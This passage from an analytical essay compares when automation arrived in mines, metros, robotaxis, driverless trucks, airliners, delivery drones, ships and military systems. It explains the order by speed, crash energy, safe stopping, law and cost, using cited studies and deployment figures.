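The savings are also modest. Suppose a train driver costs £60 an hour and carries 600 passengers in that time, while a taxi driver costs £20 an hour and makes two trips. Removing the driver saves 10p per passenger on the train and £10 per trip in the taxi. Demand for driverless metros is therefore weak, even though metros are relatively easy to automate. Cities gain more from running trains closer together, and automatic driving makes that possible even with someone in the cab.

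Labour agreements have a separate effect. In 2005, New York's transit authority tried to run the L line with one crew member instead of two at some times of day, and an arbitrator ruled that this broke its contract with the union. Automation would not have changed that ruling. But strikes can give operators a reason to automate. Paris's driverless lines have kept running through strikes that stopped much of the network.

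Rio Tinto began using driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia in 2008, but made its first driverless ore delivery by rail there only in 2018. This order is surprising because a train needs no steering and so should be easier to automate than a truck. Wages, ownership and location were about the same for both. The company had less incentive to automate the trains, since one driver can haul roughly a hundred truckloads of ore and removing drivers therefore saves far less per tonne. The trains also cross public roads outside the mine, and Rio Tinto needed approval from the national rail safety regulator. Technical difficulty contributed to the delay too, as the company had planned to finish the rail project by 2015.

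### Similar pits, different dates

Open pits look much alike from one country to another, but mines have automated at very different times. Chile had one of the first commercial fleets of autonomous trucks in 2008, at the Gabriela Mistral copper mine. By July 2025, Chile had 208 autonomous trucks, while Australia had 1,024. Robarts ranks Brazil fifth, with 1.4% of the world's autonomous and remotely operated mining equipment, so the United States can have no more than that despite its many large open pits.

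High wages help explain Australia's early lead. A truck that runs around the clock needs about four drivers, each working 42 hours a week, and a remote mine also has to fly them in and house them. But wages can't explain why China, where wages are lower, has overtaken every other country.

The number of autonomous trucks in China's pits grew almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2026. Policy and the supply of trucks are better explanations for this than the layout of the pits, which did not become less cluttered. In 2020, eight Chinese government bodies jointly called for more intelligent coal mines, and Chinese manufacturers began to supply driverless trucks in large numbers. By July 2026, the two biggest makers of autonomous haul trucks were Tonly and LGMG, both Chinese, ahead of Komatsu and Caterpillar. Some sites also grew very large, which spreads fixed costs over more trucks. The Baishihu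 coal mine had 420 driverless trucks in 2025.

The difficulty of retrofitting matters less for trucks than for metros, because a mine can replace its fleet gradually or convert the trucks it has. Fortescue has ordered 360 new battery-electric autonomous trucks for delivery by 2030. Heidelberg Materials, which runs quarries, has instead agreed to install Pronto AI's autonomous system on more than 100 trucks at its sites.

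Factory automation varies between countries in a similar way. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees and Germany has 469, while the world average is 152. Differences in what countries produce explain some of this variation. In Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the president of the International Federation of Robotics attributes China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years earlier. A forecaster could have predicted from their structure that factories and mines would automate before city streets, but would have needed to know about wages, site sizes and government plans to predict which countries would automate first.

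## The record on roads

Robotaxis arrived on public roads before driverless trucks. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020. Aurora, the first company to haul freight commercially on American motorways without a driver, started in April 2025. In the 2010s many engineers and investors had expected the reverse order. They thought driverless vehicles would move from closed sites such as mines to motorways, the next most orderly setting, and reach city streets last. Because long-distance freight spends most of its time on motorways, this implied that trucks would come before taxis.

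### The forecast that trucks would come first

In May 2016, John Markoff reported in the New York Times on a forecast that self-driving trucks might arrive before self-driving cars, because motorways have little clutter. *Want to Buy a Self-Driving Car? Big-Rig Trucks May Come First* described Otto, a start-up that Anthony Levandowski, Lior Ron and other former Google engineers had founded to automate the motorway part of truck journeys. That October, an Otto truck carried beer about 120 miles down a Colorado motorway while its professional driver sat in the sleeping compartment.

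The sociologist Steve Viscelli made a related forecast in *Driverless?* (2018), a report for the UC Berkeley Labor Center. He expected driverless trucks to run on motorways between transfer stations at the edges of cities, with human drivers taking the trailers through local streets. Boulanin and Verbruggen's SIPRI study had ranked motorways as easier than city centres the year before. Both reports compared kinds of road, while Otto's founders were betting on trucks over cars.

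Like the difference in clutter, the economics favored driverless trucks over taxis. IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter from the International Energy Agency's yearly report on electric vehicles, finds the business case even clearer for driverless freight than for taxis, because a truck without a driver needs no rest periods. Many forecasters, but not all, expected trucks to come first. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, for example, planned to launch robotaxis in San Francisco in 2019, but missed that date by years.

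Some analysts still make the structural argument. S&P Global's *The global rise of autonomous trucks and last-mile delivery* (2025) calls motorways and controlled zones ideal for a rollout because freight routes are predictable, unlike those of urban robotaxis. The IEA also describes self-driving as more mature on motorways than in dense cities. Yet it counts about 8,000 robotaxis in some 20 cities worldwide in 2025, the year driverless trucks made their first commercial trips on public roads.

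### How Waymo expanded

Waymo's first public service without drivers covered about 50 square miles of Phoenix's eastern suburbs, which have wide streets, few pedestrians and very little rain. Waymo later expanded to San Francisco, where its cars also had to handle hills, fog, double-parked vans and crowds.

| Setting | Start of public service without a driver |
|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | October 2020 |
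| Central Phoenix | Late 2022 |
| San Francisco | August 2023 (paid rides) |
| Motorways around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco | November 2025 |
| Denver, where it snows every winter | September 2026 |

Waymo's driverless robotaxi service reached 14 cities with the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo let in users gradually at first, then announced in October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

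Waymo's driverless service in California is large enough to count as regular use. It completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, which was 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard's analysis of the company's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026).

The move from suburbs to city centres fits the idea that self-driving cars reach less cluttered roads first, but their late arrival on motorways does not. Waymo's cars drove on San Francisco's crowded streets for more than two years before they carried the public on motorways. In the spring of 2026, the company stopped using motorways for more than two months but continued to operate on city streets. It resumed motorway driving at the end of July and restored access gradually.

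This comparison is stronger than one between taxis and trucks, because the company, the software and much of the fleet were the same on both kinds of road. Weak demand is also a poor explanation for why motorway service came later. Hubbard calculates that Californian rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then rose to about 357,000 in September as motorway access returned. Summer may explain part of the dip, and a larger service area part of the rise. Still, a taxi that avoids motorways is slow for long trips, so Waymo had a good commercial reason to offer motorway rides earlier.

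Driverless service came later to snowy cities, as the difficulty of sensing in snow would predict. Waymo announced tests in Michigan's snow in 2017 but did not open in a city with snowy winters until nine years later. Denver's service has not yet been through a full winter, so its opening doesn't show that the cars can work in heavy snow. Laws also make the effect of weather hard to isolate. New York, the largest American taxi market, has snow, but for most of these years its law also required a person behind the wheel.

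Permission probably mattered more at airports. Phoenix's airport accepted Waymo early. Paxton (2026) notes in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that in August 2026 the cars still reached San Francisco's airport only by back roads, and only as far as the car rental centre. San Antonio's airport accepted them in October. The roads around these airports differ too little to explain gaps of several years, but each airport negotiates its own terms.

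State permission can also expand much faster than the service. The area in Waymo's filings grew from five Californian counties to 18 in one quarter, after the regulator approved an expansion in August. Hubbard treats this as a statement of intent, because the public data don't show where the rides took place. A forecaster who used permits to date the arrival of service would date it too early in many of these places.

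### Aurora and Kodiak

Paxton, a roboticist, points out that self-driving truck companies failed even more dramatically than the self-driving car companies of the same era. By his account, after a boom began around 2016, Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, Embark collapsed after going public, TuSimple left the United States, and both Uber (which had bought Otto) and Waymo abandoned their truck programmes.

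Aurora survived and came close to meeting its own timetable. In November 2022, it planned to launch by the end of 2024 (Aurora, 2022), and it made its first driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston four months after that deadline. Weather also limited its expansion. The trucks were driving at night within three months of those deliveries, as Mobility Engineering reports, but Aurora postponed approval of driverless trips in rain and heavy wind to January 2026, according to TipRanks' *Aurora Innovation's earnings call*. Darkness hinders lidar less than it hinders people because lidar supplies its own light, but rain scatters that light and makes the road slippery.

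Aurora's driverless mileage grew steadily from a low base. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports that it had passed 100,000 miles about six months after the launch, when the company added a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso. Aurora (2026) reported 250,000 miles and ten routes by January 2026, and Paxton reports 440,000 miles by June. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone from July to September, a rate that would cover Aurora's total in about 29 hours.

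Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which made the trucks, though Aurora said that this observer did not drive. Most of the "driverless" miles above therefore had someone on board who could watch the road. In mid-2026, Aurora (2026) announced a second fleet, built on another manufacturer's trucks, with nobody in the driver's seat. Unsupervised motorway trucking thus ran for a few weeks in 2025 and resumed in 2026, after Waymo's motorway taxis had started.

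Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of 2026. Its new equipment should cost half as much as the old, and its manufacturing partner planned to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. Hirschbach, a freight carrier, has agreed to buy 500 vehicles with Aurora's system. These are plans, however, and truck companies have a long history of missing their targets.

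In line with the structural argument, Kodiak turned away from interstate motorways and hauled sand for oil drilling in West Texas, where the roads carry little other traffic. Its vice president Daniel Goff said in *Autonomous trucks are here and ready to work* that it had ten driverless trucks working there around the clock at the end of September 2025. Paxton puts Kodiak's fleet at about 35.

Motorway driving took longer. In September 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that Kodiak had completed 93% of its safety case (the documented argument that the trucks are safe enough) for long-haul driving. Later that month, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported trips on which the safety observer never took control. Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year. *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul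 freight* (Fisher, 2026) reported that on 1 December the company was still nearing its motorway debut. Kodiak's order of deployment therefore matches the first half of the old forecast, which put closed or quiet sites before motorways.

### Speed, mass and somewhere to stop

High speeds on motorways make driving harder for a machine in several ways. The table uses the stopping formula from the theory of sensing range, for a fully loaded truck at the usual American weight limit of about 36 tonnes. Kinetic energy is ½mv², where *m* is the mass and *v* the speed.

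| | Taxi in a city | Taxi on a motorway | Truck on a motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 2.3 tonnes | 2.3 tonnes | 36 tonnes |
| Speed | 11.2 m/s | 29 m/s | 29 m/s |
| Stopping distance | 16 m | 85 m | 155 m |
| Energy in a crash | 0.14 MJ | 0.97 MJ | 15 MJ |

A taxi at motorway speed needs about five times the stopping distance it needs in the city and carries about seven times the kinetic energy. A truck at the same speed carries about 16 times as much energy as the taxi. Paxton emphasises both problems, and argues that an automated vehicle should be judged by its potential for catastrophic failure, not its success rate, and that this potential is far higher on a motorway.

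His claim that only Tesla comes close to offering self-driving cars on motorways is too strong, because Waymo had already carried passengers there for months. But Waymo's pause supports his broader point.

Sensor range alone can't explain the delay on motorways. In 2020 Waymo announced a lidar with a range of about 300 m, more than three times the distance its cars need to stop on a motorway, but the cars didn't carry the public there for another five years. A sensor may detect an object at that distance without the software being able to classify it as a tyre or a plastic bag. Waymo also had to show that its software could do this reliably, which takes many miles of driving because dangerous debris is rare.

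Autonomous trucks reached the motorway at about the same time as autonomous taxis, roughly half a year earlier or later depending on whether one counts Aurora's observed trips. Crash energy explains the caution about trucks well, but if mass were decisive, trucks should have arrived long after taxis. With only two companies to compare, the timing is weak evidence that speed matters more than mass.

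A less obvious difference is that a vehicle can stop more safely on a city street than on a motorway. Waymo's cars in California stopped for help from its remote staff 161,824 times between July and September 2026, about once every 200 miles. When a taxi's software can't handle a situation on a city street, the taxi can usually stop and wait, which does little harm beyond annoying the drivers behind it. A truck that stops in a motorway lane is a serious hazard, and even on the hard shoulder it has to warn approaching traffic. So a company can run an imperfect system in a city and have people help when it can't proceed, but on a motorway the system has to resolve nearly all such situations while moving.

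Low clutter on motorways helps human drivers as well as autonomous cars, so the human standard is higher there. People have fewer fatal crashes per mile on motorways than on other American roads, since nobody crosses in front of them. If the human death rate on a motorway is half the average, Kalra and Paddock's test requires twice the distance, or 550 million miles without a death.

### Motorways first, with a driver on board

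When a person stays in the driver's seat, the expected order holds. The IEA reports that about half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 could steer and control their speed at the same time, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. The common systems work mainly on motorways, and the driver has to supervise them.

Mercedes-Benz went further in 2021 with a system that let drivers take their eyes off the road. It worked on motorways in parts of Germany and the United States, at up to 95 km/h in dense traffic and good weather, and gave the driver ten seconds' warning to take over. Emergencies allow far less time than that, so the car had to handle them by itself, which required expensive equipment. Mercedes dropped the system in early 2026 in favour of supervised systems that work in more places.

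Which errors matter most depends on whether a driver is there to correct them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a motorway system makes a mistake every 10,000 miles and a city system makes one every 1,000 miles, and that if nobody steps in, one motorway mistake in ten kills someone, compared with one city mistake in a thousand. With a driver, the motorway system is the better product because it needs help a tenth as often. Without a driver, it would kill someone every 100,000 miles on average, compared with every million miles for the city system.

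Cars make fewer mistakes on less cluttered roads, and the owner of a supervised car notices how many mistakes it makes. An unsupervised service depends on the total harm, which is the number of mistakes multiplied by the average harm from each. The forecast that driverless trucks would arrive first treated the number of mistakes as if it were the total harm.

Freight also turned out to need more than motorways. Ron, now at Waabi, another truck developer, rejects the hub-to-hub model. In Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Developers Set Stage for Large-Scale Deployment*, he calls it "crutches for autonomy" because customers want goods delivered to their doors. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, agrees and is designing for surface streets as well. A truck that serves customers directly has to handle the motorway and at least some of the city, which removes much of the advantage Otto's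 founders expected.

### Law and money

Law is the main rival explanation for why autonomous trucks arrived late. Fong (2026) argues in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* that Waymo could start in one welcoming state, Arizona, whereas trucks travel between states with different rules. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that California barred tests of autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits that August, and both still need a safety driver in California. The Teamsters, the truckers' union, have asked a court to repeal the new rules.

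California's legislature had earlier passed a bill that would have effectively banned autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Farrah (2023) approves of the veto in *California Gov. Newsom is right*.

Dallas and Houston are both in Texas, which has allowed vehicles without drivers since 2017. A driverless truck could legally have run between them nearly eight years before Aurora's did, without crossing a state border. Differences between state laws limited how far driverless truck companies could expand, and perhaps how much investors would give them, but they did not prevent the first service.

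A federal rule requires a driver who stops on the roadside to set out warning triangles within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody on board cannot do. In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, part of the Transportation Department, granted a five-year exemption. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, explains that the exemption lets Aurora and other qualifying operators use amber beacons on the cab instead. It covers only Level 4 trucks, which need no driver within their operational design domain. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*, reports that an association of independent truckers questions whether the beacons are as safe as triangles.

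BriefTea's *US Clears Cab Beacons for Self-Driving Trucks* reports that Aurora and Kodiak both described the rule as a barrier to commercial service. The regulator refused a request from Aurora and Waymo in December 2024, and first let Aurora use beacons under a temporary waiver in October 2025, six months after Aurora had launched. The rule was therefore a nuisance, but it did not decide the launch date. It probably matters more from now on, since a company can keep a few people near one route but not near hundreds of trucks across the southern states.

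*What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the Transportation Department's new strategy, which includes rules for driverless trucks and freight corridors that cross state lines. A bill in Congress would override state laws with a national framework.

The effect of money is harder to judge, because investors avoid projects they think are difficult. Waymo had richer backers than any truck company, but it also had a truck programme, which it set aside in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. Its managers had the same technology and funding for both, so the choice suggests they saw taxis as the nearer prospect. TipRanks reports that Aurora had an operating loss of $222 million in the third quarter of 2025, on revenue of $1 million. A company can't sustain losses like that if its launch slips by several years.

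Running costs don't explain the order of arrival. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects driverless trucks to become cheaper per mile than ordinary ones in 2028, though the developer Bot Auto says its trucks already are between Houston and Dallas. Robotaxis also cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in 2026, according to the IEA, but they spread anyway. Investors in both industries were willing to pay the difference.

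### How the cars compare with human drivers

In the most detailed comparison, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles by the company's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared the cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out motorways, and allowed for the many minor crashes that people never report to the police.

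| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any crash with a serious injury or death | 85% fewer |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 96% fewer |
| Injury crashes with pedestrians | 92% fewer |
| Injury crashes with cyclists | 82% fewer |
| Injury crashes with motorcyclists | 82% fewer |

The distance is long enough to show a difference this big in injuries but too short to compare deaths, because human drivers would average only about 0.6 deaths over that many miles. The researchers' employer also benefits from the result, though the underlying crash reports are public.

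The biggest improvement came at junctions, the cluttered places once forecast to be hardest for machines. People crash there because they look the wrong way, misjudge a gap or run a red light, and a car that looks in every direction at once avoids most of these mistakes. Machines can therefore outperform people early even in a domain that is hard in absolute terms.

An independent study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), compared about 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with about 35,000 involving human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of an accident were about five times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and twice as high in turns. The dawn and dusk result is consistent with a sensing problem, since low sun and changing light interfere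 with cameras.

The study compares matched accidents, so it doesn't measure accidents per mile. Its data also end in 2022 and include many cars with drivers on board. It's a better guide to where the technology was weak then than to how safe Waymo's cars are today.

The latest California figures include no comparison with human drivers. Waymo reported 201 collisions from July to September 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 collisions in the previous quarter, when it drove fewer miles. The regulator counts even the slightest contact. People rarely report a scraped bumper, so comparing this rate with police statistics would make the cars look much worse than they are.

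Truck companies have far less evidence. Aurora reports no collisions that it attributes to its system. If that held for all 440,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as 6.8 collisions per million miles, with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, so a system that crashed more than three times as often as they do could have had the same record. Aurora also decides which collisions to attribute to its system.

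### Scenes the software did not expect

City driving has produced failures that average crash rates don't show. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department complained of dozens of incidents in which robotaxis blocked fire engines or drove into emergency scenes. In October that year, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

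Engineers usually program a car to pull over when something has gone wrong. In this case the car had misidentified the problem, so the response meant to be safe caused the damage. Even in a city, where stopping is comparatively easy, a car needs some understanding of the scene to stop safely.

Waymo's cars have also had trouble with rules for rare situations. Austin's school district reported that they had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. That month a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Many of the cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at the dark junctions, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked the streets.

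One request for help every 200 miles is manageable when the requests come at random times, but a power cut triggers requests from hundreds of cars at once. To plan for this, an operator needs to know how many cars could need help at the same time. It can't work that out from how cluttered the roads are or from the average rate of requests.

### Tesla's cameras

Tesla relies on cameras alone, so its software has to estimate distance from the image. Waymo and most truck companies add radar and lidar. Cameras are much cheaper. Waymo's first commercial robotaxi carried 40 sensors and cost more than $100,000, according to the IEA, and later models cost around $70,000. But Baidu now has a car with lidar that costs less than $30,000, partly because lidar prices fell steeply in China. Leaving out lidar therefore saves much less than it used to.

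Tesla has by far the most miles, but Waymo had unsupervised taxis first, so the amount of driving data did not decide the order. The Road to Autonomy's *Truckin' Autonomously Up to Dallas* reports that Tesla's supervised driver assistance passed 10 billion miles on 3 May 2026. That is about 300 times what Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began to remove these monitors only in 2026. The IEA notes that Tesla had not yet gained Level 4 approval.

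Supervised miles can't show whether cameras alone are enough, because a driver corrects the mistakes before they become crashes. Tesla also differs from Waymo in its maps, its software and the range of roads it attempts, so comparing the two companies doesn't isolate the effect of lidar. Staffing is another unknown. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes a lawsuit in which a former operations manager alleges that Tesla severely understaffed its robotaxi programme in Houston, though this is his side of a dispute over his dismissal.

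### Scoring the predictors

Waymo's three main settings allow a small test of whether clutter or speed better predicts the order of arrival. Waymo reached the suburbs first, then the dense centre, then the motorway. Ranking the settings from least to most cluttered predicts motorway, suburbs, centre, which puts one of the three pairs of settings in the right order. Ranking them from slowest to fastest predicts centre, suburbs, motorway, because Phoenix's suburban roads are faster than San Francisco's streets. This ranking puts two pairs in the right order.

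A rule that puts slow roads before fast ones and, among slow roads, sparse before dense puts all three settings in the right order. But it is easy to find a rule that fits three cases after the fact, and a random guess would order them correctly one time in six. The weather adds some support, since Waymo and Aurora both left the worst conditions until later. So does Kodiak's move from quiet oil-field roads to the motorway, although the oil-field roads were slower as well as emptier.

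Robotaxis arrived before driverless trucks, even though trucks had less cluttered roads and a stronger business case. Taxis travel more slowly, crash with less energy, have more safe places to stop and faced more favourable laws. A single comparison between two industries can't separate the effects of these four factors. China adds little evidence, because robotaxis also spread there before motorway trucks and its companies faced the same physics.

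Autonomous heavy trucks on low-speed city streets would help show whether mass or speed is the main obstacle to automating trucks. Their arrival soon after robotaxis would suggest that it is speed, while a delay of many more years would suggest mass. California is unlikely to provide this comparison for now, because its new rules keep test trucks off roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless they are on a direct route between destinations.

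## The record in the air, at sea and in weapons

An airliner at cruising altitude has even less around it to hit than a truck on a motorway, but it travels about eight times as fast and can't pull over when something goes wrong. Low clutter has not been enough to bring airliners into unsupervised service. Engineers automated most of the flying decades before cars could drive unsupervised, yet airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit.

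### Why airliners still have two pilots

The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot near Paris in 1914 by flying past judges with his hands in the air. In 1947 a US military transport plane crossed the Atlantic under automatic control from take-off to landing, with a crew on board in case it failed. A British airliner made the first automatic landing with paying passengers in 1965, 55 years before Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public.

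These systems needed very little sensing. An early autopilot measured the aircraft's own heading, height and angle, and an automatic landing system followed radio beams from the runway. Neither had to recognise objects, and controllers on the ground kept aircraft apart and runways clear. Airliners later gained equipment that locates other aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. Driverless mines work in much the same way, with a central system that tracks every vehicle.

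Automation shrank the cockpit crew. A long-distance airliner in the 1950s might have had two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the 1980s, manufacturers were designing even large airliners for two pilots, and that number has not changed in about 40 years.

Certification is one reason. Regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this from flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, by the same formula RAND used for cars. The world's airliners fly very roughly 60 million hours a year, so the test would take the whole fleet about 50 years.

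Manufacturers therefore use the design to argue that a system is safe. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But this argument doesn't hold if the systems share a weakness or the engineers overlook one. On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic function that pushed the nose down relied on a single sensor, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

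This argument is even harder to make for a machine that replaces the pilots, because part of their job is to deal with failures the engineers didn't foresee. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of an airliner over New York, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. In 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas A380 and damaged so many other systems that the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the warnings before trying to land.

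Pilots also cause crashes. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. All 228 people on board died. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew his plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. Judging whether removing pilots would save lives requires comparing the crashes they cause with the ones they prevent, most of which never appear in accident statistics.

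Airlines operate about 35 million flights a year, so even a small difference in safety matters. If pilots save one flight in a million that a machine would have lost, removing them would cause about 35 more crashes a year.

Removing the second pilot would save little. If that pilot costs $200 an hour and the aircraft carries 160 passengers, the saving is $1.25 per passenger per hour. As with train drivers, the cost per passenger is too low to create much demand for automation. Manufacturers have nevertheless proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise. The European Union's aviation safety agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two.

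The same technology can enter service much sooner as a backup. In 2020 American regulators approved a Garmin system that picks an airport and lands a small aircraft if its pilot can't. It landed a twin-engined aircraft in Colorado in December 2025, the first time anyone had relied on it in a real emergency. Such a system is worth having if it does better than leaving the aircraft with nobody fit to fly it. China has gone further, certifying a pilotless two-seat passenger drone in 2023 and licensing two companies to sell short sightseeing flights in 2025.

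### Delivery drones

Delivery drones carry no passengers, so they are a better test of whether empty air makes autonomy easy. In December 2013, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said on American television that in four or five years drones might be delivering small packages within half an hour. Amazon began regular drone deliveries to American customers only at the end of 2022.

The American company Zipline began drone delivery much earlier by starting in Rwanda. According to *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Zipline began delivering blood there in 2016, when drone delivery was illegal in the United States. Its drones flew from a central base and dropped packages by parachute at hospitals that were slow to reach by road. The law and the urgent need for blood probably mattered more than the fact that Rwanda has fewer light aircraft than the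 United States.

Zipline had made more than 2 million commercial deliveries by January 2026 and was about to expand to Houston and Phoenix (Zipline, 2026). Food On Demand reports that its American deliveries had grown by about 15% a week for seven months. That is roughly a 66-fold increase, so the American business must have been tiny at the start. Growth can hardly continue at that rate for another year, because deliveries would multiply by more than 1,400. Wing, a sister company of Waymo, has made hundreds of thousands of deliveries and is expanding through Walmart stores.

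These services nearly meet the standard for unsupervised service, because one person oversees many drones at once. Zipline therefore reached that standard about four years before Waymo, as the claim predicts for a less cluttered domain. But Waymo grew faster. It completed 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026 alone, while Zipline took more than nine years to make 2 million deliveries.

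Sequoia Capital credits Zipline's drones with 140 million miles and no incidents, but doesn't define an incident. If an incident means a death or serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 2.1 per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. American driving results in about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The drones' record is therefore too short to prove that they are safer than delivery vans, though they may well be.

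Most obstacles for drones, such as wires, trees and people, are near the ground. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona. Wing's drones and Zipline's newer ones avoid some obstacles by hovering above a garden and lowering the package on a line.

### The rules for flying out of sight

American law has allowed drone delivery to expand only slowly. Congress first told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to integrate drones into the national airspace in 2012, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Under rules from 2016, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

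The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet, take off from sites with controlled access and keep within approved boundaries. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that they would still not be allowed to carry people.

The final rule missed the deadline of 1 February 2026 set by a presidential order. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that it was still under review on 3 December, four days before a separate deadline set by Congress. DroneXL (2026) blames the delay on a dispute over whether a drone or a crewed aircraft should give way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some circumstances, though not near airports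 or over the most densely populated areas.

The dispute is about sensing, since small aircraft are hard to spot until they are seconds away. If every aircraft broadcast its position, drones would hardly need to look for them. But private pilots would have to buy the equipment or accept a new duty to avoid drones they can barely see. A mining company can require a transmitter on every vehicle in its pit, whereas the FAA has to work out a rule with everyone who uses the airspace.

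Larger cargo drones are further behind. They carry no passengers, but a heavy aircraft can still kill people below if it falls. AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) describes an August 2026 demonstration in Louisiana in which a person still flew the aircraft from the ground.

### Ships and underwater vehicles

The open sea has little clutter, and ships are slow. Ships have had automatic steering since the 1920s, but nearly all merchant ships still have crews. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* was built to sail by itself, but it began service in 2022 with people on board. A large ship carrying 20,000 containers needs a crew of only about 25, who maintain the engines as well as keep watch, so automatic navigation would save little.

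Underwater vehicles became autonomous much earlier because they had no alternative. An underwater vehicle could not have a crew, and nobody could steer it by radio while it was submerged, because radio waves barely travel through seawater. In 2009 an underwater glider from Rutgers University crossed the Atlantic in about seven months, surfacing from time to time to report its position and receive instructions. Sensing is easier at the surface than at depth, so if sensing demands had determined the order, surface vessels would have become autonomous first.

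### SIPRI's count of military systems

Armed forces have bought autonomous systems for the air, sea and land, so their purchases allow a broader comparison. Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 dataset covers 381 military systems with at least one autonomous function. Of these, 175 were armed and 195 unarmed, and it was unclear whether the rest were armed. There were 221 aerial systems (58%), 90 on the ground (24%) and 68 at sea (18%), plus two that worked in more than one domain.

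They covered 12 large arms-producing countries. They relied on public sources, such as company websites, press reports, interviews and YouTube videos. They looked for three independent sources on each system and graded the reliability of what they found, but acknowledged that much of it was hard to verify. The dataset leaves out guided missiles and torpedoes because there were too many to cover. It probably also favours systems that manufacturers wanted to advertise over ones that armies kept secret.

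The high share of aerial systems in the dataset is weak evidence that autonomy is easier in the air. Armies buy many kinds of drone because they want to see from above, so aerial models might dominate the dataset even if autonomy were equally hard everywhere. A better test would compare the shares of all aerial, naval and ground systems that can navigate by themselves, but the dataset includes only systems that already have some autonomy.

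Most of the systems with autonomous navigation only followed a list of coordinates that a person had entered, which is often enough in empty air or open water. On land, most could navigate by themselves only in places that someone had mapped in advance and that changed little, such as the perimeter of a base.

Movement was the most commonly automated function. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could direct their own motion in some way. Only 154 systems used autonomy to help find or select targets, and a person still decided whether to attack in at least 50 of those. Forty-nine could attack without a person's direct involvement, and most of these defended against incoming missiles and shells.

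### Why air defence came early

The first automatic air defence system, the American Mark 56, dates from the Second World War, and by 2017 at least 89 countries had such systems. A forecaster who looked only at stakes would have expected lethal force to be automated last, because its stakes are some of the highest of any use.

Boulanin and Verbruggen's account suggests several reasons why missile defence was automated early. A missile crosses an almost empty background, and few harmless objects move as it does, so a system can classify it mainly by its speed and path. The defenders know which ship or base they are protecting and can tell the system where civilian aircraft will be. They may also have only seconds to respond. A person usually supervises the system and can stop it, but may not have time to consider each shot.

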